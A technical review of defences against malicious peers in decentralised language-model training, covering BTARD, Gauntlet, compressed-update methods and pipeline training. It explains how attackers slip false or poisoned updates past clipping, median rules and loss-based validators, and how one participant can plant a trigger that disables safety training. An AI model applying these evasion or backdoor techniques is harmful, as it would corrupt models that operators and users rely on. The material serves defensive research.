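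BTARD's averaging rule, CenteredClip, limits each vector's influence on the result, with the limit set by τ. The researchers compared weak clipping (τ = 10), which shortens almost no vectors in normal training, with strong clipping (τ = 1), which shortens almost half. With strong clipping and one validator, training recovered from every attack except "a little is enough". It needed a second validator to recover from that attack, and checking then took an eighth of the computing power. The peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. Without an attack, strong clipping lowered final accuracy by 0.6% and weak clipping raised it by 0.1%.

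The rival defences were the median of each entry, the geometric median and CenteredClip on a trusted server. They failed against most of the attacks, and the median of each entry did not train the network properly even without an attack. But none of them bans anyone, so their attackers could interfere for the remaining 24,000 steps of the run, while BTARD's attackers had about 150 steps. The comparison is good evidence for banning cheats, but little evidence about which averaging rule is best.

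Attacks that began at step 10,000 had about the same effect as those that began at step 1,000. Attackers that cheated only once every ten steps did less damage at their peak, and one validator was enough against them with either clipping strength. One validator was also enough when only three of the 16 peers were malicious.

### Why clipping stops large errors better than small ones

Strong clipping works well against huge vectors because it limits the seven attackers' total pull to at most 7τ. Suppose the nine honest vectors are identical and the attackers all send enormous vectors in one direction. The pulls then balance at a distance of 7τ/9 from the honest vectors, which is 7.8 for τ = 10 and 0.78 for τ = 1.

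Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) designed the "a little is enough" attack to exploit the ordinary disagreement between honest peers and get past rules that discard outliers. For each weight, the attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the values that honest peers send. They then all send the same value, chosen so that a few honest peers are further from the mean than they are.

With nine honest peers and seven attackers, the attackers can set the median if two honest values are higher than theirs. If the honest values follow a bell curve, about two in nine lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean, so the attackers all send the mean plus 0.76 standard deviations. Ranked from highest to lowest, the 16 values are then two honest ones, seven from the attackers and seven more honest ones. The eighth and ninth values, which determine the median, both come from the attackers,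 so the median moves by 0.76 standard deviations. A plain average of the same values moves by only 7/16 as much, or 0.33 standard deviations.

Baruch and colleagues also found that defences did worse than plain averaging in training. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 51 workers, a fifth of them malicious, and shifted every weight by one standard deviation. The network lost 28% of its accuracy with plain averaging, 45% with a trimmed mean, 66% with Krum, and 52% with Bulyan, which combines Krum with a trimmed mean. Plain averaging is still no defence, because the attackers could have one peer send a huge vector in case the run uses averaging.

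CenteredClip lies between the average (large τ) and the geometric median (small τ). Noise moves each honest gradient away from the honest mean in a different direction. The attackers' shared vector has no such noise, so it usually lies closer to the mean than the honest vectors do. Strong clipping then shrinks the honest peers' contributions but not the attackers'. In the example with 16 peers, the result moves from 0.33 standard deviations towards the attackers' own 0.76 as τ approaches zero. A setting that protects well against crude attacks therefore gives subtle ones more influence, and BTARD has to rely on its validators to end them.

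### A language model on 16 and 64 machines

The larger test trained ALBERT-large, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 dataset. Gorbunov and colleagues chose this model because its layers share weights, so it has only about 18 million weights and peers have little data to send. Sixteen cloud machines, each with one Nvidia T4 processor, processed 4,096 examples per step, and each run took two to three days.

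Seven of the machines attacked, starting at step 1,000 or step 5,000, and there was one validator. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but it returned to its earlier level much faster than it had first reached that level. Recovery was faster with strong clipping. Without attacks, the final loss was at most 1.3% higher than with ordinary all-reduce. Across the image and language tests, the slowest recovery took less than about 3.3% of the total training time.

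The defence added little to the length of a step. On a CPU, CenteredClip took up to 0.6 seconds of a 28.6-second step, rising to about 0.9 seconds during an attack, when it needs more repetitions to settle. On a GPU it took less than a tenth of a second. These machines had a network connection of 1 GiB per second. On household connections, messages would take longer, so clipping would account for an even smaller share of the step. The validator's computing time adds more overhead than clipping does.

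The researchers then divided the same batch among 64 machines, with 31 malicious peers and four validators. They had the resources for only one run of each of two attacks. The damage from sign flipping peaked about 20 steps after the attack began, while the random-direction attack had a weaker but longer effect. The peers banned all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its attack-free curve after about 150. The two runs suggest, though weakly, that the method does not depend on having a small group.

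The language-model tests left out delayed gradients, which had done little harm, and the two attacks that use the honest peers' average. One of those two was the only attack that had made a second validator necessary in the image tests. To learn the average, the attackers would need an extra all-reduce in every step, which is hard to do efficiently on separate machines. This would not necessarily stop a real attacker, because Baruch and colleagues showed that attackers can estimate the mean and standard deviation from their own gradients when everyone draws from the same data. Seven machines in one building could exchange those gradients quickly.

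The attackers also followed fixed scripts. They sent false gradients and, as validators, did not report each other. None returned wrong averages, accused honest peers or used mutual removal against them, although Gorbunov and colleagues discuss all these tactics. No peers joined during a run, and peers left only when banned, so the tests did not cover churn or the probation rule for newcomers. The tests measured accuracy and loss, which would not reveal a backdoor.

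### A later attack on clipping, and a limit on step length

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that evades CenteredClip. In the original version by Karimireddy and colleagues, the server clips every new vector around the previous step's result, and one round of clipping is enough if that result is a good starting point. Every participant receives this result, so attackers know the centre in advance. They can send vectors that are close enough to the centre to escape clipping but point at an angle to the direction of training. In image classification, the attack lowered test accuracy by up to 33%.

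BTARD is less exposed to this trick because it repeats the clipping until the result no longer depends on the starting point. With strong clipping, this takes up to 50 repetitions, and Gorbunov and colleagues found that stopping earlier reduced the final accuracy. Attackers can still hide within the clipping distance, but validators can catch them. The experiments of Özfatura and colleagues had no recomputation checks, so they show a weakness in the averaging rule but do not break the whole protocol.

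Another approach is to limit the length of the whole step. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) combines the peers' momentum vectors with a robust rule and then rescales the result to length one. Attackers may still turn the step in a wrong direction, but they cannot make it longer. In tests that included sign flipping and "a little is enough", the method performed better than momentum without rescaling. However, its language model had only about 0.4 million weights, and only three of the 20 workers were malicious.

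### What changes with a billion weights

Small errors in each weight add up as models grow. If attackers shift each of d weights by 0.76 standard deviations, the whole vector moves by 0.76·√d standard deviations, which is 760 for a million weights and about 25,000 for 2³⁰ (roughly a billion). *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) points out that the gradients of modern networks typically have more than 2³⁰ entries, and that at this size the error bounds of weaker averaging rules are loose enough to permit real attacks.

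Stronger rules keep the result within about √ε·s of the honest average, a bound that does not grow with the number of weights. Here ε is the malicious share and s is the honest vectors' standard deviation in the direction where they vary most. In *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026) say that finding this direction takes so much computation for large language models that most of these rules cannot achieve their guarantees in practice. They name RandEigen, which looks for outliers in random low-dimensional projections, as the best rule that can.

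Huang and colleagues then got past RandEigen for a benign purpose. Some participants wanted to mark a jointly fine-tuned model so that they could later prove it had learned from their data. They adjusted their updates to resemble ordinary ones while keeping a small, consistent signal. With 13.3% of the data marked, the probability of the signal in the finished model arising by chance was about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Adding a watermark changes a model much less than ruining it does, but the experiment confirms that small changes in a constant direction can survive a strong filter and accumulate.

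Most tests of robust averaging on larger language models use easier conditions than BTARD's. Dolatabadi and colleagues replaced all-reduce with Krum and Bulyan when training a 0.6-billion-parameter Llama model and found no significant effect on convergence. Their attackers corrupted the signals between pipeline stages but did not attack the averaging, so the result shows that these rules can run at that size without harming training, but not whether they would stop false gradients.

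Some methods for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task, give attackers much less to falsify. In *FeedSign* (Cai, Chen and Zhu, 2025), all peers nudge the weights in the same random direction and check whether the loss on their own data falls. Each sends a one-bit vote, and the majority decides whether the model moves forwards or backwards along that direction. A malicious peer can therefore do no more in a step than cast a wrong vote. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters this way, but their attack test with one malicious peer in five used ViT-large, a much smaller image model.

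*Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) also estimates gradients from changes in the loss, and combines the estimates with a trimmed mean. On RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, the worst attack reduced accuracy by about 1% at classifying the sentiment of sentences and by 7–8% on two other tasks. Models trained with methods of this kind learn very little per step. The analysis by Cai and colleagues assumes that only a few directions matter in fine-tuning, and there is no reason to expect this when a model learns from scratch.

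In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) attacked the 1.2-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 while it learned to sort news stories into four categories. They compared four defences. Accuracy ranged from 89.2% with Multi-Krum, which averages several of the vectors that Krum ranks highest, to 91.4% with their own method, which also uses each participant's past updates. They reported no run without a defence and none without an attack, so the results show how the methods compare but not how much harm any of them prevented. The task was also much easier to protect than training from scratch, because the model had already been pretrained, its original weights stayed frozen, and participants trained only small added matrices, taking several steps alone before each exchange.

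## Defending training that sends rare, compressed updates

BTARD's peers share a full gradient after every batch. To save bandwidth, peers in the larger internet runs train alone for many steps, send only a small part of each update, or both. This weakens the defences described so far, because a validator can no longer repeat a peer's work from public information alone, and rules such as the median have hardly any overlapping values to compare.

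### DiLoCo, DeMo and SparseLoCo

The pseudo-gradient that a peer reports after training alone for H steps is

Δ = θ(before) − θ(after H steps),

where θ is the list of weights. If local training raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, its entry in Δ is −0.03. The old weights come first so that peers can use Δ like a gradient, by subtracting it.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, trained language models this way with H = 500. Each worker updates its own copy of the model with AdamW, a common variant of the Adam optimiser. The workers then average their pseudo-gradients and update the shared model with momentum:

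m(t) = β · m(t−1) + Δ̄(t),
θ(t) = θ(t−1) − α · (Δ̄(t) + β · m(t)).

Here Δ̄ is the average pseudo-gradient, m is a sum of past averages that fades by a factor β each round, and α is the size of the outer step. In the main test, eight workers continued training a model with 150 million weights and reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Ordinary data parallelism with the same computing power reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. But each DiLoCo exchange still contains one number for every weight.

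*DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) kept the exchange at every step but shrank the message. Each peer keeps its own momentum, a fading sum of its gradients, and cuts it into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers. A discrete cosine transform, the operation behind JPEG images, turns each block into the strengths of 4,096 wave patterns. The peer sends only the k strongest from each block, then subtracts from its momentum some or all of what it sent, so that the rest can build up and be sent later. The peers' messages are added and converted back, and every weight moves by the same fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of the result. For a model with about a billion weights and k = 16, each processor sent 55 MB per step instead of 2,417 MB, and the model did about as well on standard tests.

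SparseLoCo, which Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, introduced, combines local steps with compression. In round t, peer r computes

a(t) = β · e(t−1) + Δ(t),
s(t) = Q(Top-k(a(t))),
e(t) = a(t) − s(t),

and all R peers then apply

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − (α/R) · Σ s(t),

where the sum runs over the peers. Top-k keeps the k entries with the largest absolute value in each chunk of 4,096 and sets the others to zero. Q rounds each value that remains to one of four levels, which takes two bits. The peer stores whatever it did not send in e, its *error-feedback* buffer.

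Suppose a chunk has only four weights and a peer may send one value per round. Its pseudo-gradient is (0.9, −0.5, 0.2, 0.1), so it sends 0.9 and keeps (0, −0.5, 0.2, 0.1). In the next round the pseudo-gradient is (0.3, −0.4, 0.1, 0.1). With β = 0.95 and no rounding, the peer multiplies the leftovers by β and adds them to get (0.3, −0.875, 0.29, 0.195), so it sends −0.875 for the second weight. Small changes in a steady direction build up this way until the peer eventually sends them.

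The buffer also replaces DiLoCo's outer momentum, since both carry past updates forward. Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods by training models of 512 million weights on 10 billion tokens with eight workers. The last column below is the size of one update multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Final loss | Size of one update | Exchanges | Total per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
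| Ordinary data parallelism | 2.69 | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB |
| DiLoCo | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
| DeMo, 0.78% of values | 2.83 | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of values | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of values | 2.79 | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB |

The peers that trained *Covenant-72B* used SparseLoCo with 30 local steps per round and sent 64 values from each chunk of 4,096. Each value sent takes 12 bits for its position and two for its size, so a compressed chunk takes 896 bits, compared with 131,072 for the full chunk in 32-bit numbers. An update to all 72 billion weights is therefore about 2 GB instead of 288 GB.

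### Why a validator can no longer simply repeat the work

A BTARD validator recomputes a single gradient, but at Covenant-72B's settings it would have to repeat 30 steps of 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or about 11.8 million tokens. This would take no larger a share of the run's computing power, because the training done in each round grows by the same factor.

The larger obstacle is that the result also depends on the peer's private state. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), DiLoCo's workers keep AdamW's two running averages per weight between rounds instead of resetting them. SparseLoCo's error-feedback buffer adds a third number per weight. For 72 billion weights, this state is 216 billion numbers, or 432 GB even at two bytes each, which would take almost two hours to send at 500 megabits per second. The alternative to sending it is to replay everything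 the peer has done since it joined.

Sending the state would not be enough either, because a malicious peer could write a harmful update into its error-feedback buffer and then do the rest of the round honestly. A validator that starts from this buffer would get the same result as the peer and approve it. To prevent this, peers would have to publish a hash of their state after every round, and validators would have to check each round's starting state against the previous round's hash.

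Rounding differences between processors are already a problem for BTARD. They can grow over 30 steps, and top-k selection can magnify them. If the 64th and 65th largest values in a chunk are nearly equal, two honest machines may send different positions.

Nous Research, the company behind DeMo, faced the same difficulty with Psyche, its network for training over the internet. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a plan to give two peers the same data and test whether their compressed updates are similar enough. It would combine three measures:

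- The Jaccard index is the share of elements that two sets have in common. Two lists of 64 positions that share 60 have 68 different positions between them, so they score 60/68, or 0.88.
- The Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the values.
- The Hamming distance counts the places where the two updates differ.

No single measure is enough. If validators applied the Jaccard index only to positions, an attacker could reverse every sign and still score a perfect 1. Setting the limits is harder, because strict limits would lead to accusations against honest peers, while loose ones would let an attacker push the model slightly in the same direction every time. Nous Research says there is a need to measure how far such pushes could steer a run, and calls practical verification "still an open problem".

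Long rounds also increase the share of a run that each false update affects. In BTARD's 16-peer setting, an attacker could expect to send about 27 false gradients, which would affect 0.1% of the steps in a 25,000-step run. If the peers exchanged updates only every 30 steps, the run would have 833 rounds, and 27 false updates would affect 3% of them.

Small updates remove one weakness of BTARD, the need to trust another peer's average of a slice. Because an update is only about 2 GB, every peer can download all the selected updates and average them itself, as in the Covenant-72B run. A peer that averages wrongly only spoils its own copy. However, everyone can read the storage that holds the updates, so an attacker can study honest updates before sending its own. It could estimate the honest average from early uploads, which would take an extra all-reduce in BTARD.

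### Why the median gives zero

If each of 20 peers independently sends 64 of every 4,096 values, each weight receives about 0.3 entries on average (20 × 64/4,096). About 73% of weights receive none, 23% receive exactly one and 4% receive two or more. The median over all 20 peers counts missing entries as zeros, so it can differ from zero only where at least ten peers send a value for the same weight. This happens to fewer than one weight in a trillion, so in a typical round the median would leave all 72 billion weights unchanged. Honest peers learn from similar text, so their choices will overlap more than independent choices would, but they would have to overlap far more for the median to be useful.

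Taking the median of only the entries that arrive is worse, because a peer that is the only one to send a value for some weight then controls that weight's update. Recommender systems have a similar problem, since each user's device updates only the few items that user has interacted with. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (2025) describes attacks in which the median returned the malicious gradient. In the worst case, attackers who knew everyone's gradients and made up 3% of participants reduced the system's performance by over 20% despite the median.

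Krum fails in a different way. Two honest updates that share almost no positions are nearly at right angles, so if each has length 1, the squared distance between them is about 2. The squared distance from either of them to an all-zero update is only 1. With 19 honest peers and one attacker that sends only zeros, the attacker's score is 17 and an honest peer's is about 33. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, so it would choose the all-zero update and training would stop.

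One remedy is to make all peers report the same positions. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) describes a method in which the server sends everyone the same mask in each step, and tests it against the "a little is enough" and inner product manipulation attacks. But peers then cannot choose to send their largest values, and much of SparseLoCo's advantage comes from sending those values. When Sarfi and colleagues added compression with error feedback to local training, sending the largest values clearly improved the final loss, while sending random ones made it slightly worse.

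The method in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) lets workers choose their largest values to send. Each worker sends compressed changes to a running estimate, and the server applies a robust rule to the full-length estimates instead of the sparse messages. The server must store a separate estimate for each worker, which would take almost 6 terabytes in 32-bit numbers for 20 peers and 72 billion weights.

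### How Gauntlet scores an update

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that tests whether a peer's update improves the model, without checking whether the peer did the prescribed calculation. Peers may use more data or better settings than the standard script, and they earn more if this helps. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in its own tokens. Lidin and colleagues first used it with DeMo to train Templar-1B, a 1.2-billion-parameter model, in an open run.

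The *validator* in Gauntlet is separate from the training peers. Bittensor has several validators, each with a deposit it can lose for dishonest or faulty work. For simplicity, though, the validator with the largest deposit supplies the official copy of the model and the list of peers whose updates count, so the peers must trust it for both.

Each round ends with a short window in which peers must upload their updates to cloud storage, which records the time. The validator then picks a few peers at random (five per round for Templar-1B) and measures how much each one's update lowers the loss on a small random sample D of the training text:

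LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D).

A positive score means the update helped. The step size β is smaller than the normal learning rate because a single peer's update is noisier than the averaged update, so a long step along it could raise the loss even if the peer is honest.

Scores vary so much between rounds that comparing peers' scores from different rounds would tell us little. Rankings within a round are more consistent, so the validator feeds them into OpenSkill, a rating system similar to chess ratings but for games with many players. The resulting LossRating rises when a peer outscores the others in its group.

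A peer could earn a good rating without any training by copying someone else's update, or by registering twice and sending the same update under both names. To prevent this, the validator assigns each peer its own portion of text and compares the LossScore on that text with the LossScore on random text. A peer that trained on its portion should usually do better there. The validator keeps a running score

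μ(new) = γ · μ(old) + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore on assigned text − LossScore on random text),

where the sign is +1 or −1. For an honest peer, μ stays clearly above zero. For a copier, the sign is little better than a coin toss, so μ drifts towards zero.

The validator also runs cheap checks on a larger group, which always includes the peers currently in use. It looks for late or missing uploads and for tensors (blocks of weights) with the wrong shape or number type. Each peer must also report two weights from every tensor of its model, and the validator computes

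SyncScore = (1/(αN)) · Σ |θ(validator) − θ(peer)|

over the N reported weights. Since DeMo moves each weight by α in every step, the result shows roughly how many steps apart the two copies are, and a peer fails if it is above 3. This check finds peers that have fallen behind by accident. It does little against malice, because a peer with a correct copy can report correct weights and still send a false update. Every failed check multiplies μ by 0.75, so four failures in a row reduce it to about a third.

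Finally, the validator multiplies the two measures:

PeerScore = μ · LossRating.

The G peers with the highest scores (G = 15 for Templar-1B) each get a weight of 1/G in the average, and all other peers get zero. Payment depends on the square of the gap between a peer's score and the lowest score. Squaring makes it more profitable to run one strong peer than ten weak ones. This discourages Sybil attacks for money, but it does not deter an attacker who doesn't care about being paid.

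### One round of scoring

In a made-up example, four peers start with μ = 0.80, and γ is 0.9. Peer A follows the standard script. Its update lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.497 on random text and from 2.520 to 2.515 on its assigned text. The LossScores are 0.003 and 0.005, so the sign is +1 and μ becomes 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 = 0.82.

Peer B trains on twice as much data, passes the test on assigned text, and has built up a higher rating over earlier rounds. Peer C copies A's update, which scores 0.003 on random text but only 0.0028 on C's assigned text, which A did not use. The sign is therefore −1, and C's μ drops to 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.1 = 0.62. Peer D uploads too late, so the validator ignores its update and multiplies its μ by 0.75.

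| Peer | μ | LossRating | PeerScore | Share of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, follows the script | 0.82 | 25 | 20.5 | 24.7% |
| B, uses more data | 0.82 | 30 | 24.6 | 75.1% |
| C, copies A | 0.62 | 25 | 15.5 | 0.2% |
| D, uploads late | 0.60 | 25 | 15.0 | 0% |

If G were 2, the average would include only A's and B's updates, weighted equally. In another round C might have received +1 by luck, so the validator needs many rounds to tell a copier from an honest peer.

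### Equal lengths and equal steps

A high score gets an update into the average but does not limit its influence on the result. For Templar-1B, Gauntlet therefore rescales the selected updates to the same length before averaging them, so that no peer can dominate by sending larger numbers. The peers then keep only the sign of the average for each weight, as DeMo does, so every weight moves by exactly the step size α.

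The protection against oversized updates comes mainly from the rescaling. Lidin and colleagues write that badly scaled updates often get poor loss scores, but in their algorithm the validator also takes the sign of an update before testing it, so an update multiplied by 1,000 would score the same as the original. They report that rescaling greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine peers in practice, but they give no measurements of the attacks. They also report that it did not slow convergence in a simulation with only honest peers.

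The sign step limits how far a weight can move, but an attacker can easily reverse the direction when the honest peers' values add up to nearly zero. If 14 honest peers' values for some weight total +0.02 and an attacker contributes −0.05, the sum is −0.03, and the weight moves a full step in the wrong direction.

SparseLoCo has no sign step. In the Covenant-72B run, Gauntlet instead scaled updates relative to their median length, which limits the total size of an update but not how the sender distributes it over the weights. An honest update has about 1.1 billion nonzero values, so a peer that put the same length into a single value could make that value more than 30,000 times as large as a typical honest one, unless another check limited individual values.

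### A bad update that arrives before the peer loses its place

Lidin and colleagues name two remaining weaknesses. The scoring may fail to detect some malicious behaviour, and a peer may send a bad update before its score falls. For example, a single update could be large enough to disrupt the average. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an undated explainer on the network, describes a similar incident in which someone disrupted the whole training system one Christmas Day by sending pseudo-gradients with very large values. The developers spent 48 hours on repairs and then strengthened the defences.

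Rescaling prevents the simplest version of this attack, but an attacker can still reach the top 15 through honest work and then send harmful updates of normal size. If 100 peers have registered and the validator scores five at random per round, it measures the effect of a given peer's updates only once every 20 rounds on average. Between these measurements, it checks the top 15 only for timing, format and synchronisation. Even when the attacker fails a loss test, its rating may fall slowly because the rating reflects its earlier work. In the example above, one failed test on assigned text would lower μ only from 0.82 to 0.64.

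The validator could avoid this delay by testing every update before using it. *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) describes such a rule, called BANT. A trusted server uses a small dataset to compute almost the same difference in loss as Gauntlet does, but for every worker at every step. It ignores any gradient that raises the loss on its data, whatever the sender's past record, and weights the others by how much they lower the loss, averaged over time.

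Molodtsov and colleagues prove convergence with only one honest worker, even if the set of attackers changes from step to step, whereas BTARD's proofs need about nine in ten workers to be honest. Molodtsov and colleagues' method doesn't need an honest majority because the server checks each gradient against its own data rather than against other workers' gradients. The remaining error depends on how much the workers' data differ and on the size N of the server's dataset, and the part that depends on N shrinks roughly as 1/N. They also extend the analysis to workers that take several local steps.

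The idea goes back to Zeno, a 2019 algorithm, but Molodtsov and colleagues found a mistake in its convergence proof. Zeno's server draws a fresh sample in each step and uses it to choose the update. The proof assumes that the loss on that sample is an unbiased estimate of the true loss at the new weights, but the estimate is biased because the new weights depend on the sample.

These theorems do not apply to Gauntlet, which scores only some of the peers, converts scores into rankings and gives the top-ranked peers equal weight. But they suggest that scoring every selected update in the round that uses it would be worth the extra work. Molodtsov and colleagues tested BANT on models for image classification, heart recordings and ranking, so its behaviour in language-model pre-training is unknown.

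### What a loss score on ordinary text can miss

For a small step, the LossScore is approximately

β · (∇L · Δ),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the validator's sample and the dot stands for the inner product. Suppose a malicious peer computes an honest update and adds a second part at right angles to ∇L. The inner product, and so the score, hardly changes. A model with billions of weights has a vast number of such directions. Most of them probably do nothing of interest, but an attacker can look for one that changes the model's behaviour on inputs that ordinary text does not contain.

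A backdoor does that, since the trigger almost never appears in the validator's sample. *Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang et al., 2026) showed that one malicious participant could plant a trigger that switches off a language model's safety training, even though the server checked for harmful answers and rejected updates that lowered performance on normal tasks. The attack worked 80% of the time, and the detection rate was 7%. The server's tests differed from Gauntlet's loss score, but both are likely to miss harm that appears only when the trigger is present.

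Damage to rare abilities can also go unnoticed. If one document in 10,000 is in a particular language, a random sample of 100 documents contains none in that language 99% of the time. An update that ruins the model's performance in that language would pass almost every test on such a sample, and could even slightly improve performance on other text.

Gauntlet's data rules create another weakness. A peer must train on its assigned text but may add any other text, because Lidin and colleagues want to reward peers that process more. A malicious peer can therefore train on its assigned text, pass the comparison with random text, and mix in poisoned examples that nobody else sees. Peers in BTARD can't add their own text, because public seeds determine what they train on.

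### Few tests with malicious peers

No published experiment up to December 2026 appears to have measured, under controlled conditions, how malicious peers affect pre-training with DiLoCo, DeMo or SparseLoCo. The simulations of Gauntlet had three peers and no attacker. One peer followed the standard script, one processed 800,000 tokens per round instead of 400,000, and one paused for three rounds, then continued from an outdated model. Gauntlet's rating quickly separated them. This is good evidence that the rating rewards extra work and detects peers that have fallen out of sync, but not that it detects peers trying to deceive it.

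The closest experiments each leave out part of the problem. According to a summary of their work, Tang and colleagues attacked training with local steps, the method used in the 10-billion-parameter run INTELLECT-1, but their attack targets the safety training of finished models. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) attacked decentralised reinforcement learning, where peers exchange written answers to prompts instead of pseudo-gradients. Its attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time after as few as 50 training iterations. Two defences, one checking how probable the answers were under the model and the other using another language model to judge them, stopped everything except answers that were correct but needlessly long.

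Other studies test pre-training under attack but use none of the three methods. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) trained a small language model on simple children's stories while Byzantine workers sent false updates. With robust averaging, the most harmful attack raised perplexity per byte from 2.27 to 2.36 with AdamW, and from 1.88 to 1.94 with a version of Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of an update across directions. This suggests robust averaging can work well with modern optimisers, at least when all workers send updates for every weight.

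The most informative test of Gauntlet would use attackers that first earn a good reputation. Bolatov and colleagues tested a similar attack, in which the attackers behave honestly for 50 steps before they deviate, but the defence in that study keeps no ratings for them to exploit. Testing Gauntlet this way should not take a prohibitive amount of compute. Sarfi and colleagues ran many comparisons of SparseLoCo on models with 178 million and 512 million weights, and they could repeat some of those runs with a few malicious workers.

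## Attack experiments on peers that hold only some of the layers

BTARD and Gauntlet both need peers that hold the whole model. In a pipeline, each peer holds only one stage and directly uses the output of untrusted peers, so pipeline training needs different defences.

### How SWARM routes a batch

In SWARM, a system by Ryabinin and colleagues, several peers hold identical copies of each stage, and no peer has a fixed partner in the next one. Programs called *trainers* send small batches of text through the model. A trainer uses the distributed hash table to find the peers serving the first stage, sends its batch to one of them and gets activations back. It sends these to a peer in the second stage, and continues this way until the last stage computes the loss. It then sends the activation gradients back through the stages. Each peer adds up its weight gradients over many batches before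 the peers in its stage average them by all-reduce.

A trainer chooses the peer with the least total processing time so far, so a peer that works twice as fast gets twice as many batches. If a peer doesn't respond, the trainer sends the batch to another peer in the same stage. Training can continue as long as every stage has at least one working peer. Every few minutes, a peer from the least busy stage moves to the busiest one.

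Slow connections matter less as models grow. If a layer multiplies n × n matrices, its arithmetic grows as n³, but the activations it sends grow only as n². On links of 500 megabits per second with a round trip of 100 milliseconds, Ryabinin and colleagues found that GPUs were busy 3% of the time with the small layers of BERT-base and 60% of the time with layers as large as GPT-3's. They also trained a model with about a billion weights for roughly four weeks on 400 cloud processors that the provider could withdraw at any time. The loss curve resembled that of ordinary data-parallel training. These experiments included unreliable machines but no dishonest ones, and SWARM does not check the activations that peers send.

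### Why robust averaging fails between stages

Robust aggregation works because honest peers' gradients are all noisy estimates of the same vector. Activations are not estimates of a shared vector. If one peer in stage 4 processes a recipe and another processes a court judgment, their activations should differ. The next stage needs the activations for the text it is processing, and the median of the two would describe neither text. *Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) adds that a run with only one pipeline has no second set of activations to compare.

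The peers of one stage could still use a robust rule when they later average their weight gradients, but most of those gradients would already be corrupted. Suppose two of the eight peers in each of 13 stages are malicious and alter everything they handle. A batch then passes through only honest peers with probability 0.75¹³, or about 2%. For the other 98% of batches, honest peers would correctly calculate gradients from corrupted inputs, so nearly all the vectors given to Krum or the median would be wrong. In data-parallel training, the same share of malicious peers would corrupt only a quarter of the gradients.

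One bad activation can also cause honest peers to be flagged as malicious. Suppose a malicious peer in stage 4 introduces an error of size 1, each later stage increases it by half, and a check flags any error above 3. The error is 1.5 after stage 5, 2.25 after stage 6 and about 3.4 after stage 7, so the check flags a peer in stage 7 that calculated correctly. False gradients cause the same problem for peers in earlier stages. Dolatabadi and colleagues call this the *cascading effect*.

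### Doing the work twice

Lu and colleagues published the first attacks on this kind of training. They fine-tuned language models with 350 million to 7 billion weights, each split across six machines. Only one machine could be malicious in each step, but it could change between steps. The first and last machines were always honest. In the forward attack, the malicious machine reversed the sign of its activations. In the backward attack, it replaced the gradients with random noise.

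When the attacks hit 70% of training steps, perplexity rose at least sevenfold in 11 of 12 tests. For a 350-million-weight model trained on web text, it went from 41 to about 3,580 under either attack. When the attacks hit 30% of steps, the results were erratic, and in 7 of the 12 tests the attacked model did better than the unattacked one. Lu and colleagues suspect that the unattacked models had overfitted, or learned their training examples too closely, which would make them a poor baseline. The tests don't show how much occasional attacks harm a model.

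In the defence that Lu and colleagues propose, each stage also stores a copy of the previous stage's layers. For example, stage 5 checks stage 4 as follows:

1. Stage 4 sends stage 5 its output together with the input it started from.
2. Stage 5 runs that input through its copy of stage 4's layers and compares the result with stage 4's output.
3. Stage 3 sends its own output directly to stage 5 as well, and stage 5 checks that stage 4 used it as its input.

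Without the third step, stage 4 could invent an input, calculate honestly from it and pass the test. If a check fails, stage 5 raises an alarm, but the culprit remains unknown, since stage 4 may have cheated, stage 5 may be lying, or stage 3 may have sent them different values. Lu and colleagues therefore route all messages through a trusted central server, so that stage 3 can send only one version. After an alarm, the server skips stages 4 and 5 for that batch and passes stage 3's output straight to stage 6. This avoids restarting the step but leaves out an honest stage along with the malicious one.

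Lu and colleagues argue from logic, not from measurements, that their method detects every attack. Their argument requires that the attacker control only one stage at a time. If stages 4 and 5 collude, stage 5 can stay silent, and no other stage has a copy of stage 4's layers. The argument also requires the original and repeated calculations to match exactly, which is doubtful when volunteers own different graphics cards.

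In tests with forward attacks in half of all steps, the defended models reached a lower perplexity than models trained without attacks in all eight comparisons. For a 7-billion-weight model trained on web text, perplexity was 3,077 under attack without the defence, 53 under attack with it, and 103 with no attack. Lu and colleagues suggest that skipping layers reduced overfitting. The defence clearly prevented the collapse, but the attack-free baseline is again too weak to reveal any smaller harm.

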